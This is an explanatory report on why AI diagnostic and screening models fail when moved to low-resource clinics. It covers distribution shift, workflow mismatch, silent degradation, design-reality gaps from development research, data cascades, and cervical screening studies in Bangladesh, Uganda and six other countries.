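# How AI systems fail when deployed far from their training context in low-resource settings

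## What does it mean to use an AI system far from its training context?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read X-rays, identify crop diseases or score applications for benefits learn the task from past examples, and they tend to do best on cases that resemble those examples. In medicine, most of the examples come from well-equipped hospitals in richer countries. Clinics, farm services and public offices in poorer countries often adopt the finished systems and use them on different people, with different machines, fewer staff and smaller budgets. Medical researchers and computer scientists measure how accuracy changes after such a move. Researchers in an older field, information and communication technology for development (ICT4D), study why many digital projects in poorer countries fail or go unused.

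An invented example helps to separate the things that can go wrong. A teaching hospital in a capital city trains a model to find tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The model gives each image a score from 0 to 100, and anyone whose image scores above 60 gives a sputum sample for laboratory testing. At the hospital, the model finds nine in ten tuberculosis cases. The health ministry then installs it in a rural clinic a day's drive away.

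The clinic's portable X-ray machine produces greyer images than the hospital's fixed one, and many of the patients are retired miners with old lung scars from dust. The model misses some cases of tuberculosis and wrongly flags many of the scars. A difference like this between a model's training data and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift.

The model also needs an internet connection, and the clinic's fails most afternoons. Results then arrive the next morning, after patients who walked three hours to the clinic have gone home, so even perfectly accurate results would not help them. This is a workflow mismatch, a conflict between what a system needs from staff and patients and what they actually do (ICT4D researchers call this a design-reality gap). Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings*, reviewed 44 studies and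 concluded that success in these settings depends less on advanced technology than on basics such as electricity, connectivity, orderly records and trained staff.

Silent degradation is a fall in performance after launch that produces no error message and no visible change in the output. For example, a technician might replace the X-ray detector eighteen months after launch, and the model might then start to miss a third of cases while the screen still shows a number between 0 and 100. The failure is even harder to notice because patients whom the model wrongly clears go home.

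The three failures overlap, since the new detector also causes distribution shift, but they need different repairs. Retraining on local images might make the model more accurate on miners' lungs, but it would not fix the internet connection.

### How the data can differ

Each case in a dataset pairs an input x, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a row of blood results, with an outcome y that the model tries to predict, such as whether the patient has tuberculosis. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y) describes how often each outcome occurs. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, describes how likely a patient with a particular input is to have the disease. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) sort distribution shifts by which of these quantities changes.

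In covariate shift, only P(x) changes: the inputs look different, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. *CheXstray* (2022), a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models after deployment, lists common causes in medical imaging, including new protocols, equipment updates and a different mix of patients. The portable X-ray machine is an example of this kind of shift. Nobody has tested the model on images like the ones this machine produces, so nobody knows how reliable the model's scores are for them.

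Label shift, or prevalence shift, occurs when a disease becomes rarer or more common, so P(y) changes, but sick people still look as sick as before, so P(x|y) stays fixed. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data with little disease and then used during an outbreak.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same signs indicate a different disease. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from the pandemic, in which a patchy haze on chest X-rays might be classed as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The miners' scars can also cause concept shift, because a shadow that usually indicated tuberculosis in the capital may usually be scarring from dust in the mining district.

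The definitions overlap. Bayes' rule gives P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x), so a change in the disease rate alone also changes the probability of disease for a given input. Suppose one in two patients with a certain shadow has tuberculosis in a place where 20% of all patients have it. Where only 1% do, the same shadow signals tuberculosis in about one patient in 26. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates what varies under each kind of shift and marks P(y|x) as changing under prevalence shift too. The kinds differ in what stays constant, which affects how developers can repair a model. If sick and healthy patients each look as they did before, developers can often correct for a new disease rate without fully retraining the model. For concept shift, the same paper reports no known method designed to handle it in the paper's own field, which estimates how common each class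 is.

These changes can appear as soon as a model is deployed at a new site, or develop gradually at a site where it is already in use. Guan and colleagues treat both cases as the same mathematical comparison between two samples of data, but warn that a gradual decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Any statement about accuracy needs a reference standard, the best available measure of the truth. This might be a laboratory culture for tuberculosis or a panel of specialists for a tissue slide. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition that the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it that the test clears. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the output leads to action. If the rural clinic lowers it from 60 to 40, the model will catch more tuberculosis, but more healthy people will be sent for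 sputum tests.

A nurse looking at an alarm needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is ill. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, and it depends on how common the disease is. With prevalence p, it equals

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Take a model with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, and let it screen 1,000 people in each of two places.

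| | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| True alarms | 180 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 8% |

The model is the same in both settings. In the first, the laboratory runs 260 confirmatory tests to find 180 patients, or fewer than one and a half tests per patient found. In the second, it runs 108 tests to find nine patients, or twelve per patient found, and a clinic with a small stock of tests may run out before it reaches those patients. Staff who see eleven false alarms for every true one may also stop acting on alarms.

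Sensitivity and specificity often change when a model moves to a new setting, although the example assumes a pure prevalence shift, in which they stay the same. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a British model that detects COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests and ran it on patient data from four British hospital groups and two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam. They measured its ability to rank patients with the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. It was between about 0.76 and 0.82 at the British sites, 0.58 at the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 at the one in Hanoi.

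The difference in prevalence, 4% to 12% in Britain against 75% and 65% in Vietnam, cannot explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC compares patients who have COVID-19 with patients who don't, and the proportions of the two groups do not affect it. The patients' data must have differed, either because their illnesses differed or because the hospitals recorded them differently. Every measurement that the British and Vietnamese datasets shared had a different median. The Vietnamese hospitals treated only infectious diseases, so their patients without COVID-19 probably had other illnesses that disturb blood results. The records also held some extreme values, including a haemoglobin level so low that Yang and colleagues considered it highly unlikely.

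The threshold also transferred poorly. The team had set it to catch 85% of cases. It caught 69% at two of the British sites and 91% in Ho Chi Minh City, where it also flagged 86% of the patients who did not have COVID-19. These figures imply that about 76% of the alarms in Ho Chi Minh City were correct. That is higher than the 69% in the table, but an alarm added almost no information because 75% of all the patients there had the disease. Further training on Vietnamese data raised the AUROC to 0.71 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.65 in Hanoi, still well short of the British results.

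### What makes a setting low-resource

A low-resource setting is a place where staff, equipment, connectivity, laboratory tests or money are scarce. Most, but not all, are in low- and middle-income countries. *Social resource as a critical and overlooked factor for patient safety* notes that the term "low-resource setting" avoids generalising about whole countries and allows for variation within them. *User-centered design and related participatory approaches in digital health innovations*, the protocol for a review of digital health projects, includes projects for underserved populations in rich countries if they respond to those populations' lack of resources. Published statistics still mostly group countries by national income, so country figures have to stand in for conditions in particular clinics.

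The first effect of scarcity is to widen the shift from the training context. Older equipment produces different inputs, and paper or fragmented records leave some inputs missing. The Vietnamese registry lacked several measurements that the British model normally used. When Yang and colleagues removed those measurements, the model's AUROC fell by roughly 5% to 10% even on British patients.

Low-resource settings also have few of the specialists and tests that would expose an AI system's errors. *Characteristics and Distribution of Radiologists in Saudi Arabia* reports 127 radiologists per million inhabitants in the European Union and 1.7 in Ghana. *The Diagnostic Evolution of Haematological Neoplasms* reports that Tanzania had about one pathologist per million people in 2020, compared with one per 20,000 in high-income countries. *Analysis of Anatomical pathology laboratory capabilities in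 eastern Democratic Republic of Congo* found six pathology laboratories in the region, all in three of its eleven provinces, which left more than 22 million people without access to cancer diagnosis.

Conditions also differ between levels of the same health system. For African countries, *Proceedings of essential health care package development, in Botswana and Sierra Leone* cites a median availability of essential diagnostics of 19% in basic primary care facilities and 68.4% in hospitals. When a model is moved from a hospital to a village clinic, staff therefore lack many of the diagnostics that could be used to check it. Even well-funded monitoring faces a similar problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that directly testing whether a disease rate has changed requires true outcomes from after the launch,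 and calls the shortage of them fundamental.

An AI system can still work well far from its training context. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides to grade prostate cancer. The test set was 339 slides from a private hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. Two Iraqi pathologists provided the reference grades, and a Norwegian pathologist also graded a subset. The models agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other (0.801 against 0.799 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Results also stayed consistent on a low-cost compact scanner.

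The test conditions were easier than daily practice in Erbil, because the team cut fresh slides from stored tissue to replace older ones that had faded, and did all the scanning at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden. Still, the models worked on tissue from Iraqi patients. Stained prostate tissue apparently looks much the same in Erbil as in Stockholm, whereas blood results in a Vietnamese infectious-disease hospital look quite different from those in a British emergency department, so national income alone would not have predicted which model would work in its new setting.

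### Where clinical AI has been tested

Local tests would settle the matter case by case, but hardly any exist for the poorest countries. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, searched the medical database MEDLINE up to January 2024 for studies of AI that regulators had approved or clinicians already used. They found 510 studies and excluded 339 for incomplete data on patients or performance. Of the remaining 171, 164 reported where their patients lived. Of these patient groups, 62.2% came from high-income countries, 32.9% from upper-middle-income countries, 4.9% (about eight studies) from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries.

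In the country or city where they were developed, the models averaged 82.9% accuracy, against 77.3% for human practitioners on the same cases. Elsewhere they averaged 74.1%, against 76.3% for practitioners, a gap that chance could explain. The two model averages pool different models and diseases, so the drop of nearly nine points doesn't measure how much accuracy any single system lost when it was moved. In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7% and the practitioners 82.2%. Chen and colleagues read results of this kind as rough parity because the difference was not statistically significant, but with about eight studies, a real gap of that size could easily go undetected. They caution that where specialists are few and overworked, matching the local practitioners may still fall short of safe care.

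Other counts, using different criteria, gave similar results. *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective* (Yang, Nair and colleagues, 2024) found one study from a low-income country, Mozambique, among 159. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found three such studies among 3,106. Multi-country trials, which might compare the same system in different countries, are also rare. *Beyond the Growth* (Kwon, 2025) counted 51 among 585 trials in the World Health Organization's registry.

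Restricting the search to poorer countries changes little. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* (Duraisaminathan Valli, Tingle and colleagues, 2026) found 475 studies, including 305 from China and five from low-income countries. Only 12 described a system used in patient care, and most of those were pilots or trials. Rich countries also have less evidence than their number of approved products suggests. HealthDay (2026) reported an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, which found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

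The searches for most of these reviews ended before language models, the technology behind chatbots, reached many clinics. *Large language models in healthcare*, a later review, found fewer than three studies from each of sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America. Larger studies have begun to appear. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with local clinicians on questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities.

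## What did earlier evaluations of technology in development projects find?

Governments and aid agencies had been installing information systems in poorer countries for decades before AI arrived. In this literature, an information system, such as a computerised land register or a village internet centre, includes the people and procedures around the software and equipment. Richard Heeks, a development researcher at the University of Manchester, reports in *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries* that most of these projects failed totally or partially. He traced the failures to mismatches between a system's design and its users' actual circumstances.

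*Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) gives Heeks's three categories of project outcome. In a total failure, an organisation never puts the system into use, or abandons it immediately. In a partial failure, the system misses major goals or has significant undesirable effects. In a success, most stakeholder groups reach their major goals without significant undesirable effects. A summary of Heeks's paper by The Communication Initiative also counts projects that collapse after a year or two as partial failures, and notes that the people involved may never have agreed on the main goals.

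### The design-reality gap

System designers make assumptions about the place where people will use their system, for example that the power stays on or that staff keep records in a certain form. Heeks called the difference between these assumptions and local conditions the design-reality gap, and argued that a wider gap makes failure more likely. Gaps can occur in seven dimensions, known by the initials ITPOSMO: the information a system uses, its technology, the work processes around it, people's objectives and values, the staff and their skills, the way the organisation is managed and structured, and other resources, chiefly time and money.

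Heeks also described three patterns that tend to produce wide gaps, which Silvia Masiero explains in *The Origins of Failure* (2016). Country context gaps arise when an organisation copies a system from a Western country into a developing one without adapting it to local conditions. Hard-soft gaps arise when designers reason in purely technical terms and leave out people, politics and culture. Private-public gaps arise when a government takes over a system built for private companies and barely adapts it. An X-ray tool built for fee-paying hospitals in Europe could produce all three gaps in a public clinic in Malawi.

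To turn the idea into a number, assessors give each dimension a score from 0, for no gap, to 10, for a gap very likely to cause failure, and add up the seven scores. Ayoung and Abbott (2021), in *Minding the Design Reality Gap*, reproduce a table, adapted from Heeks, that converts the total into a forecast:

| Total | Forecast if nobody closes the gaps |
|---|---|
| 0–14 | May well succeed |
| 15–28 | Might be a partial failure |
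| 29–42 | Might fail totally, or might well be a partial failure |
| 43–56 | May well fail |
| 57–70 | Will almost certainly fail |

The invented rural clinic from the previous section, with its tuberculosis model from the capital, can serve as an example. An assessor might score the project like this:

| Dimension | What the design assumes | What the clinic has | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sharp images of typical patients | Greyer images, many old dust scars | 6 |
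| Technology | A constant internet connection | A connection that fails most afternoons | 8 |
| Processes | Patients who wait for the result | Patients who leave for a three-hour walk home | 7 |
| Objectives and values | A wish to find more tuberculosis | The same wish, and worry about using up the sputum tests | 3 |
| Staffing and skills | A radiographer | A nurse with two days' training | 6 |
| Management systems and structures | A district office that deals with faults | A district office where nobody has that job | 5 |
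| Other resources | Money for tests and repairs every year | A grant that lasts one year | 7 |
| **Total** | | | **42** |

The method is most useful for choosing what to fix. Software that runs without the internet might cut the technology gap to 2. It might also cut the process gap to 3, because results would arrive while patients are still there. Together, these changes would lower the total to 32. If a longer budget also cut the last gap from 7 to 3, the total would fall to 28, which is in the band for a possible partial failure.

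The forecast is much less reliable. If a second assessor had scored objectives and values at 4 instead of 3, the original total would have moved up a band. Ayoung and Abbott acknowledge that the scores are subjective. They add that the method records constraints but not the forces that might help a project succeed despite them, and that it allows for only one design, although users may have had their own idea of what the system should do.

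Their own study applied the scoring to eight government telecentres, public rooms with computers and internet access, in Ghana's Upper East Region. Thirty users, eleven centre managers and eight local officials scored the seven dimensions, and the researchers added their own scores. The average total was 44.8, meaning the programme "may well fail". But five of the eight centres had closed before the assessment, so the result described failure more than it predicted it. Every individual score also fell between 5 and 8, so either people were rating the programme as a whole or the scale does little to distinguish a working centre from a closed one.

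The interviews are more informative than the totals. The largest gap, 7.2, was in time and money. Unpaid electricity bills had closed three centres, and most centres still had the computers they opened with between 2005 and 2007. Managers and owners kept few or no records of use, maintenance or income, which made the gaps hard for them to see.

### How many projects fail?

The best-known failure rates come from Heeks, who estimated in 2003 that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were successes. E-government means computer systems in public administration, so the figures do not describe clinics or farms. Partial failure is also a broad category, since it includes systems that reach all their goals but have one significant undesirable effect.

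Later writers disagree about where the three percentages came from. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* calls them estimates. Masiero describes them as survey data, and warns that such data depend on time and place and that nobody has produced newer figures. Governance Now's *Execution tripping e-gov* credits them to a World Bank study. The abstract of Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* says only that a majority fail totally or partially, and the evidence supports that claim better than it supports any exact percentage.

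Later accounts of the World Bank's evaluation of its own technology projects also gave differing failure rates. ICTworks, a website for people who work on such projects, read it as showing a failure rate of 40% to 70%, and praised the bank's openness. LIRNEasia's *How evaluations get reported* (2012) disputed a higher figure, 80%, arguing that the evaluation had mainly criticized targeted schemes to bring phone and internet access to places the market did not serve. General reforms and support for private investment had done more for poor people's access. LIRNEasia argued that the 80% figure made no sense unless targeted schemes had received 80% of the money.

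A deeper weakness of the bank's method was that it judged projects against the objectives in their own loan documents, as a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog pointed out. Whether a project looked successful could therefore depend on how ambitious its objectives were. The method also did not estimate what would have happened without the project. For example, the evaluation credited reforms in Armenia with a rise in mobile phone penetration from 10% in 2005 to 85% in 2009, but mobile phones were spreading quickly in many countries in those years, so some of that rise would probably have happened anyway.

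More recent work is similarly pessimistic but offers no firmer numbers. Nzuza and Siebörger (2025), in *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects*, cite research finding that ICT4D projects still fail more often than they succeed, and that this has changed little over time. Their review covers 20 articles and excludes health and education. ICTworks reports that ten of the 20 blamed poor understanding of the local context, the most common explanation for failure. This count doesn't establish how often poor understanding caused failure, because successful projects may have misunderstood their local context too.

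### The ration cards of Kerala

Masiero studied a system that people did use. The Indian government sells rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene at subsidised prices to poor households, which need a ration card to buy them. In the southern state of Kerala, an application for a card could take many months. By August 2010 an estimated 600,000 applications were waiting, mostly because one central office, the Rationing Inspector's, had to process them all.

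A month later the state launched the Ration Card Management System. Applicants could now file online at government-run telecentres instead of queuing at a regional office. Masiero interviewed 126 people involved in the ration scheme between November 2011 and September 2012, and found that online applications had almost entirely replaced paper ones. Telecentres reported that filing them was among their most requested services. Yet applicants still waited a long time for their cards. The designers had computerised the application but done very little about the Inspector's office, where staff had no computer training and hardly knew the software.

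Masiero calls this an expectation failure, information systems researcher Kalle Lyytinen's term for a system that does not deliver what its stakeholders expect. People used the completed system, and it had removed a queue they disliked. In Heeks's terms, there was still a gap in objectives, between faster cards and a more convenient form. Heeks's category of partial failure also covers missed goals, so Masiero presents the work as extending the theory rather than replacing it.

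Masiero extends the analysis by looking for the cause of the gap, checking seven kinds of cause (informational, technological, financial, organisational, cultural, historical and institutional) against the evidence from Kerala. Ignorance was an unlikely cause, because the designers worked closely with the department that ran the Inspector's office. Lack of technology was also unlikely, because less technologically advanced states already used similar software. So was lack of money, since staff at the agency that built the system said that computerising the office would have cost no more than other tools the state was buying.

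The remaining explanations were political, cultural and historical. State elections were due in 2011, and telecentres were more visible to voters than a faster back office. Kerala also has a long tradition of civic activism, which made a service that dealt directly with citizens more attractive. Masiero thinks institutional resistance among the Inspector's staff played a smaller part. The case for a political motive is largely circumstantial, and the evidence of disappointment comes from interviews because the government had not yet surveyed the results.

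Still, the diagnosis leads to a different remedy. Under the original model, an assessor who found the gap might have arranged a workshop to tell the designers where the bottleneck was, which they probably already knew. Masiero instead suggests persuading the public that the back office matters, so that politicians have a reason to fix it.

The case also shows a problem with adding up scores. A project with a gap of 10 in its objectives and none elsewhere would total 10, which the table lists as "may well succeed". A tuberculosis model that fitted a clinic perfectly but missed most cases could get the same total. High use doesn't prove success either, since thousands of people may use a service because they have no other way to apply.

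### Amplification and the end of the pilot

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research lab in India, offered a broader explanation for uneven results. In his 2010 essay *Can Technology End Poverty?*, he argued that technology amplifies the capacity and intent that people and institutions already have, but cannot replace them where they are missing. If a school with good teachers and a school whose teachers rarely come are given the same computers, the first may benefit greatly and the second not at all, which would widen the gap between them.

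Some of the evidence from Ghana fits this idea. Some centre managers scheduled time for teachers from nearby schools to use the telecentres for computer lessons, which added to existing teaching. The district assemblies that owned the centres were short of money, and some sent spare employees when managers asked for specialists. Ayoung and Abbott concluded that the centres were fit for purpose but failed largely because their owners lacked commitment and the government lacked the budget.

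Toyama's claim is hard to test, though, because an observer can nearly always find weak capacity after a failure and strong capacity after a success. Researchers would have to measure capacity before a project starts and then see whether it predicts the results. Mobile phones also complicate the claim, because private companies brought them to many poor people whom public programmes had failed to reach. Weak public institutions therefore do not always keep a technology out. Toyama could reply that owning a phone is different from benefiting from it.

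A diagnostic tool that finds twice as many people with tuberculosis helps them only if the clinic has drugs and someone to follow up the patients. A strong hospital can act on the extra diagnoses, but a weak clinic may only identify more people it cannot treat.

Capacity also explains why a successful trial may be a poor guide to later use. ICT4D researchers use the word "pilotitis" for the tendency of projects to remain small trials. Prinsloo and Adebesin (2023) observe in *A Synthesis of the Causes of ICT4D Projects’ Pilotitis* that many pilots in low- and middle-income countries have had little success when others tried to replicate them elsewhere. A pilot often comes with a grant, new equipment and outside staff who make repairs, and all of these can disappear when the pilot ends.

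The Ghanaian telecentres were a national programme, not a pilot, but they show what happens to a project once the initial investment is used up. When prepaid electricity ran low, one manager had to ask the district for money and wait two or three days for more credit. Some staff used the skills they had learned at the centres to get better-paid jobs elsewhere. A six-month trial would have ended before most of these problems appeared.

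Nzuza and Siebörger nevertheless list gradual introduction, including pilots to test whether a project can grow, among the factors behind success. The two findings are compatible if the pilot uses the money, staff and connections that the clinic will have afterwards. Otherwise it mainly tests whether the project works with grant support. Who should pay after the grant ends is a separate problem.

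### Data cascades

The work described so far concerns ordinary software, which follows rules that its programmers wrote. An AI model learns from data, so it can learn errors caused by a badly kept register or a dirty lens. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, studied how such problems spread. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses that affect health, safety or livelihoods. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Health and wellness was the largest field, with 19 people.

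The Google Research team defined a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which problems with data cause harm later on. In one example, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when specks of dust appeared on the images. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

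The researchers identified four main types:

| Source of the cascade | All interviewees | India | East and West Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world, such as moved cameras or dirty sensors | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the field of use | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting incentives between developers and their partners | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
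| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Trouble with the physical world was most common among the American interviewees, so it is not limited to poor countries. The other three problems were most common in Africa, where most developers had to collect data from scratch with local partners, while the Americans could mostly build on existing sources. But only 14 interviewees were African, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points in the African results.

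A lack of local expertise can distort a model, as happened when a team in India built a system to predict where poachers would strike. Wildlife patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team then learned that the data was missing most poaching attacks. Had the patrollers followed the model, they might have overpatrolled some areas and left others open to poachers. They could catch the error because they knew the area, but there may be nobody who can do this where a model replaces scarce expertise.

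The developers interviewed for the paper knew that data mattered, but publishing new models brought them prestige and jobs, while work on data was slow and hard for managers to reward. Funders and clients were also reluctant to pay for good data, especially in India and Africa.

The percentages measure how many interviewees recalled a cascade, not how many AI projects fail. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and personal contacts, and could not watch anyone at work because of the pandemic. They interviewed only people who build AI, and a nurse or a patroller might have described other problems or noticed the same ones sooner.

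### What carries over to AI

This literature gives several reasons to expect trouble when AI is introduced in poor clinics, even if it remains accurate. A tool designed around a hospital's internet connection, staff and budget will meet the same gaps between design and local conditions as earlier software. Developers may automate the step that a minister can show to voters and leave the bottleneck alone, as in Kerala. If Toyama is right, well-run hospitals will gain more than struggling ones. A pilot with its own technicians will probably look better than the service that follows it. A 2016 study by Liliana Fernández Gómez and Heeks, in the Global Development Institute's *Digital Development working papers*, has already applied the gap model to big data in Colombia's public sector.

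The older failures, though, were mostly easy to see. "When the internet breaks down, nobody comes here again," a telecentre manager told Ayoung and Abbott. In Kerala, a family could tell that its ration card had not arrived. When a model wrongly clears a patient of tuberculosis, the patient and the nurse who read the score are both unaware of the error. Neither Heeks's seven dimensions nor Masiero's seven causes explain how a system's outputs could become wrong while it still appeared to work.

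Of the earlier studies, the one by Sambasivan and colleagues comes closest to the subject of this report. Sensors drifted, cameras moved and lenses collected dirt, and the resulting cascades of problems sometimes took two or three years to emerge. Developers were completely unaware of the most severe cascades as they built up. The main warning sign the study lists is the system's performance in use, but measuring that requires checking its outputs against correct answers, which a clinic without a radiologist or a laboratory usually can't do. The study also doesn't measure how much accuracy any model lost.

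Suppose an assessor returned to the hypothetical clinic just after the technician replaced the X-ray detector and the model began to miss cases. The offline software would still be running and the longer budget would still be in place, so the assessor would probably score the project at 28 again.

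## Why do image-reading systems lose accuracy in new clinics?

A tuberculosis model can miss cases after a clinic replaces its X-ray detector because the model works only on pixel values, the numbers that record the brightness or colour of each point in an image. During training, a computer adjusts the model until its calculations on those values separate images of sick patients from images of healthy ones. A different lamp or a smear on the lens also changes the values, and the model has no other information to distinguish such a change from disease.

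### How a clinic changes the image

Suppose, to simplify greatly, that the tuberculosis model from the capital flags any patch of lung at least 30 units brighter than its surroundings, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). On the hospital's X-ray machine, a typical patch of disease measures 160 and the lung around it 120, a difference of 40, so the model flags the patient. The rural clinic's portable machine produces less contrast, shrinking every difference to 60% of what it was at the hospital. The same patch is now only 24 units brighter than the lung around it, so the model does not flag the patient.

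Developers could easily repair this error by lowering the cut-off from 30 to 18. The model would then flag exactly the patches it flagged before, because the weaker contrast leaves the patches in the same order of brightness. But if the portable machine also added speckle that often made patches of healthy lung stand out by 24 units too, any cut-off low enough to catch the disease would also flag many healthy people. The clinic would then need better images or a different test.

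Real models combine thousands of such measurements, and their developers often don't know which ones matter most. The camera affects sharpness and colour, and the room lighting affects brightness. The operator chooses the distance, focus and framing, so an inexperienced one may leave the diseased area out of the picture.

A model can lose accuracy even if both places use identical machines, because their patients differ. Scars from an old infection can resemble a new one, and a cataract clouds the lens of the eye, making photographs of the retina hazy whatever the camera. Hospitals treat many people with advanced, obvious illness, while screening in villages finds more early disease, which leaves smaller marks. Among people without tuberculosis, most healthy villagers have clear lungs, but those who come to a clinic with a cough may have another lung disease that looks like it.

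### Cervical screening in Bangladesh and Uganda

In many poorer countries, nurses and midwives screen for cervical cancer by visual inspection with acetic acid (VIA). They apply dilute acetic acid to the cervix and look for patches that turn white, which may be precancerous. Inspectors often disagree about the same patient. The Manipal Academy of Higher Education in India built SAKHI, a modified Android phone, to make the readings more consistent. It photographs the cervix before and after the acid, then shows a red light for "examine further" or a green light for "nothing found".

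The developers trained the software on 102 images, 42 positive and 60 negative, all labeled by a single expert. They tested it by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the images, training on the rest, testing on the ones held back, and repeating until every image has been tested. The software was right about 98% of the time, but all the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the result doesn't show how well the software works with a camera or operator not represented in that collection. Because one expert supplied all the labels, the software may have learned that expert's habits along with the signs of disease.

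*Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening*, by Koot, Kabukye and colleagues, describes midwives' use of the device on floating hospitals in Bangladesh and in government health centres in rural Uganda. Fifteen midwives examined 1,183 women who had tested positive for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers. Each midwife entered her own finding before the device displayed its result, and her finding determined the woman's care.

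Six gynaecologists then reviewed 285 of the women's images. They agreed with 91.3% of the device's green lights but only 19.7% of its red ones. The first figure is high partly because most of the images were negative. The gynaecologists found 32 positives in the 248 images that the researchers used to score the midwives, so a device that always showed green would have been right 87% of the time. If SAKHI had matched its cross-validation results of 99% sensitivity and 97% specificity, about 83% of its red lights would have been correct in a group like this one.

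Some of the false alarms were deliberate, because the developers had set the software to err on the side of caution and intended the red light to cover infections and polyps as well as precancer. But blood and mucus on the cervix also triggered it, and midwives reported red lights for women they were sure had no lesion.

The gynaecologists rejected 38 of the 285 images. Twenty were too dark, blurred, badly stained or covered in mucus, and 18 did not show enough of the cervix. The midwives had to adjust the phone's zoom while holding a speculum steady, and many eventually asked an assistant to operate the phone. The rejection rate was 17.5% in Uganda and 2.6% in Bangladesh. Koot and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker preparation and supervision in Uganda. The rate fell after more training.

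SAKHI still gave a result for all 38 rejected images, 20 red and 18 green, because its software could output only red or green. A woman whose unreadable image got a green light has in effect not been tested, although her record shows a normal result. The researchers suggest adding an orange light that would make the midwife retake the picture.

The midwives' accuracy also appears to have fallen in the field. *Artificial intelligence and visual inspection in cervical cancer screening* describes a test before the study in which health workers read 83 existing images on a computer screen and caught 80% of the positives. In the clinics they caught 62.5%, or 20 of 32. With so few cases, chance could explain much of the drop, but Koot and colleagues also point to time pressure and stress. Both the midwives and the device may have done worse than measured, because the gynaecologists judged photographs,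 not biopsies, and would also have missed any lesion outside the frame.

### A new phone or a new country?

The clinics in Bangladesh and Uganda probably differed from SAKHI's training data in several ways at once, so the study can't show which difference reduced accuracy most. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the country in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*. They had trained a model on 17,013 images of 9,462 women, taken with specialised cervical cameras and digital single-lens reflex cameras. The model sorts images into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. They then tested it on 1,669 images of 580 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand, which clinicians had taken with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone.

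The table gives the AUROC for each test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test images | Normal against the rest | Precancer or cancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that the training data included | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| New phone, all six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| New phone, Bolivia only, after training on the phone's images from the other five countries | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The original model classified none of the new phone's images as normal, so a clinic relying on it would have had to follow up every woman. Once the training data included the phone, the model found precancer in Bolivia almost as well as it had on the original cameras, although it had never processed a Bolivian image. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a new device reduces the model's performance more than a new country does. When they mapped the features that the model extracted from each image, the images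 grouped by device but not by country.

The map is good evidence that the phone changed the images, but the accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The second test changed the countries as well as the camera, since the original images came from places such as Costa Rica and the United States. The patients also differed, because clinicians in Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand photographed only women who had already tested positive on VIA. More than half of the women in the "normal" group came from Cameroon and Thailand, so a health worker had already judged them abnormal by eye, and their images would be hard to classify on any camera.

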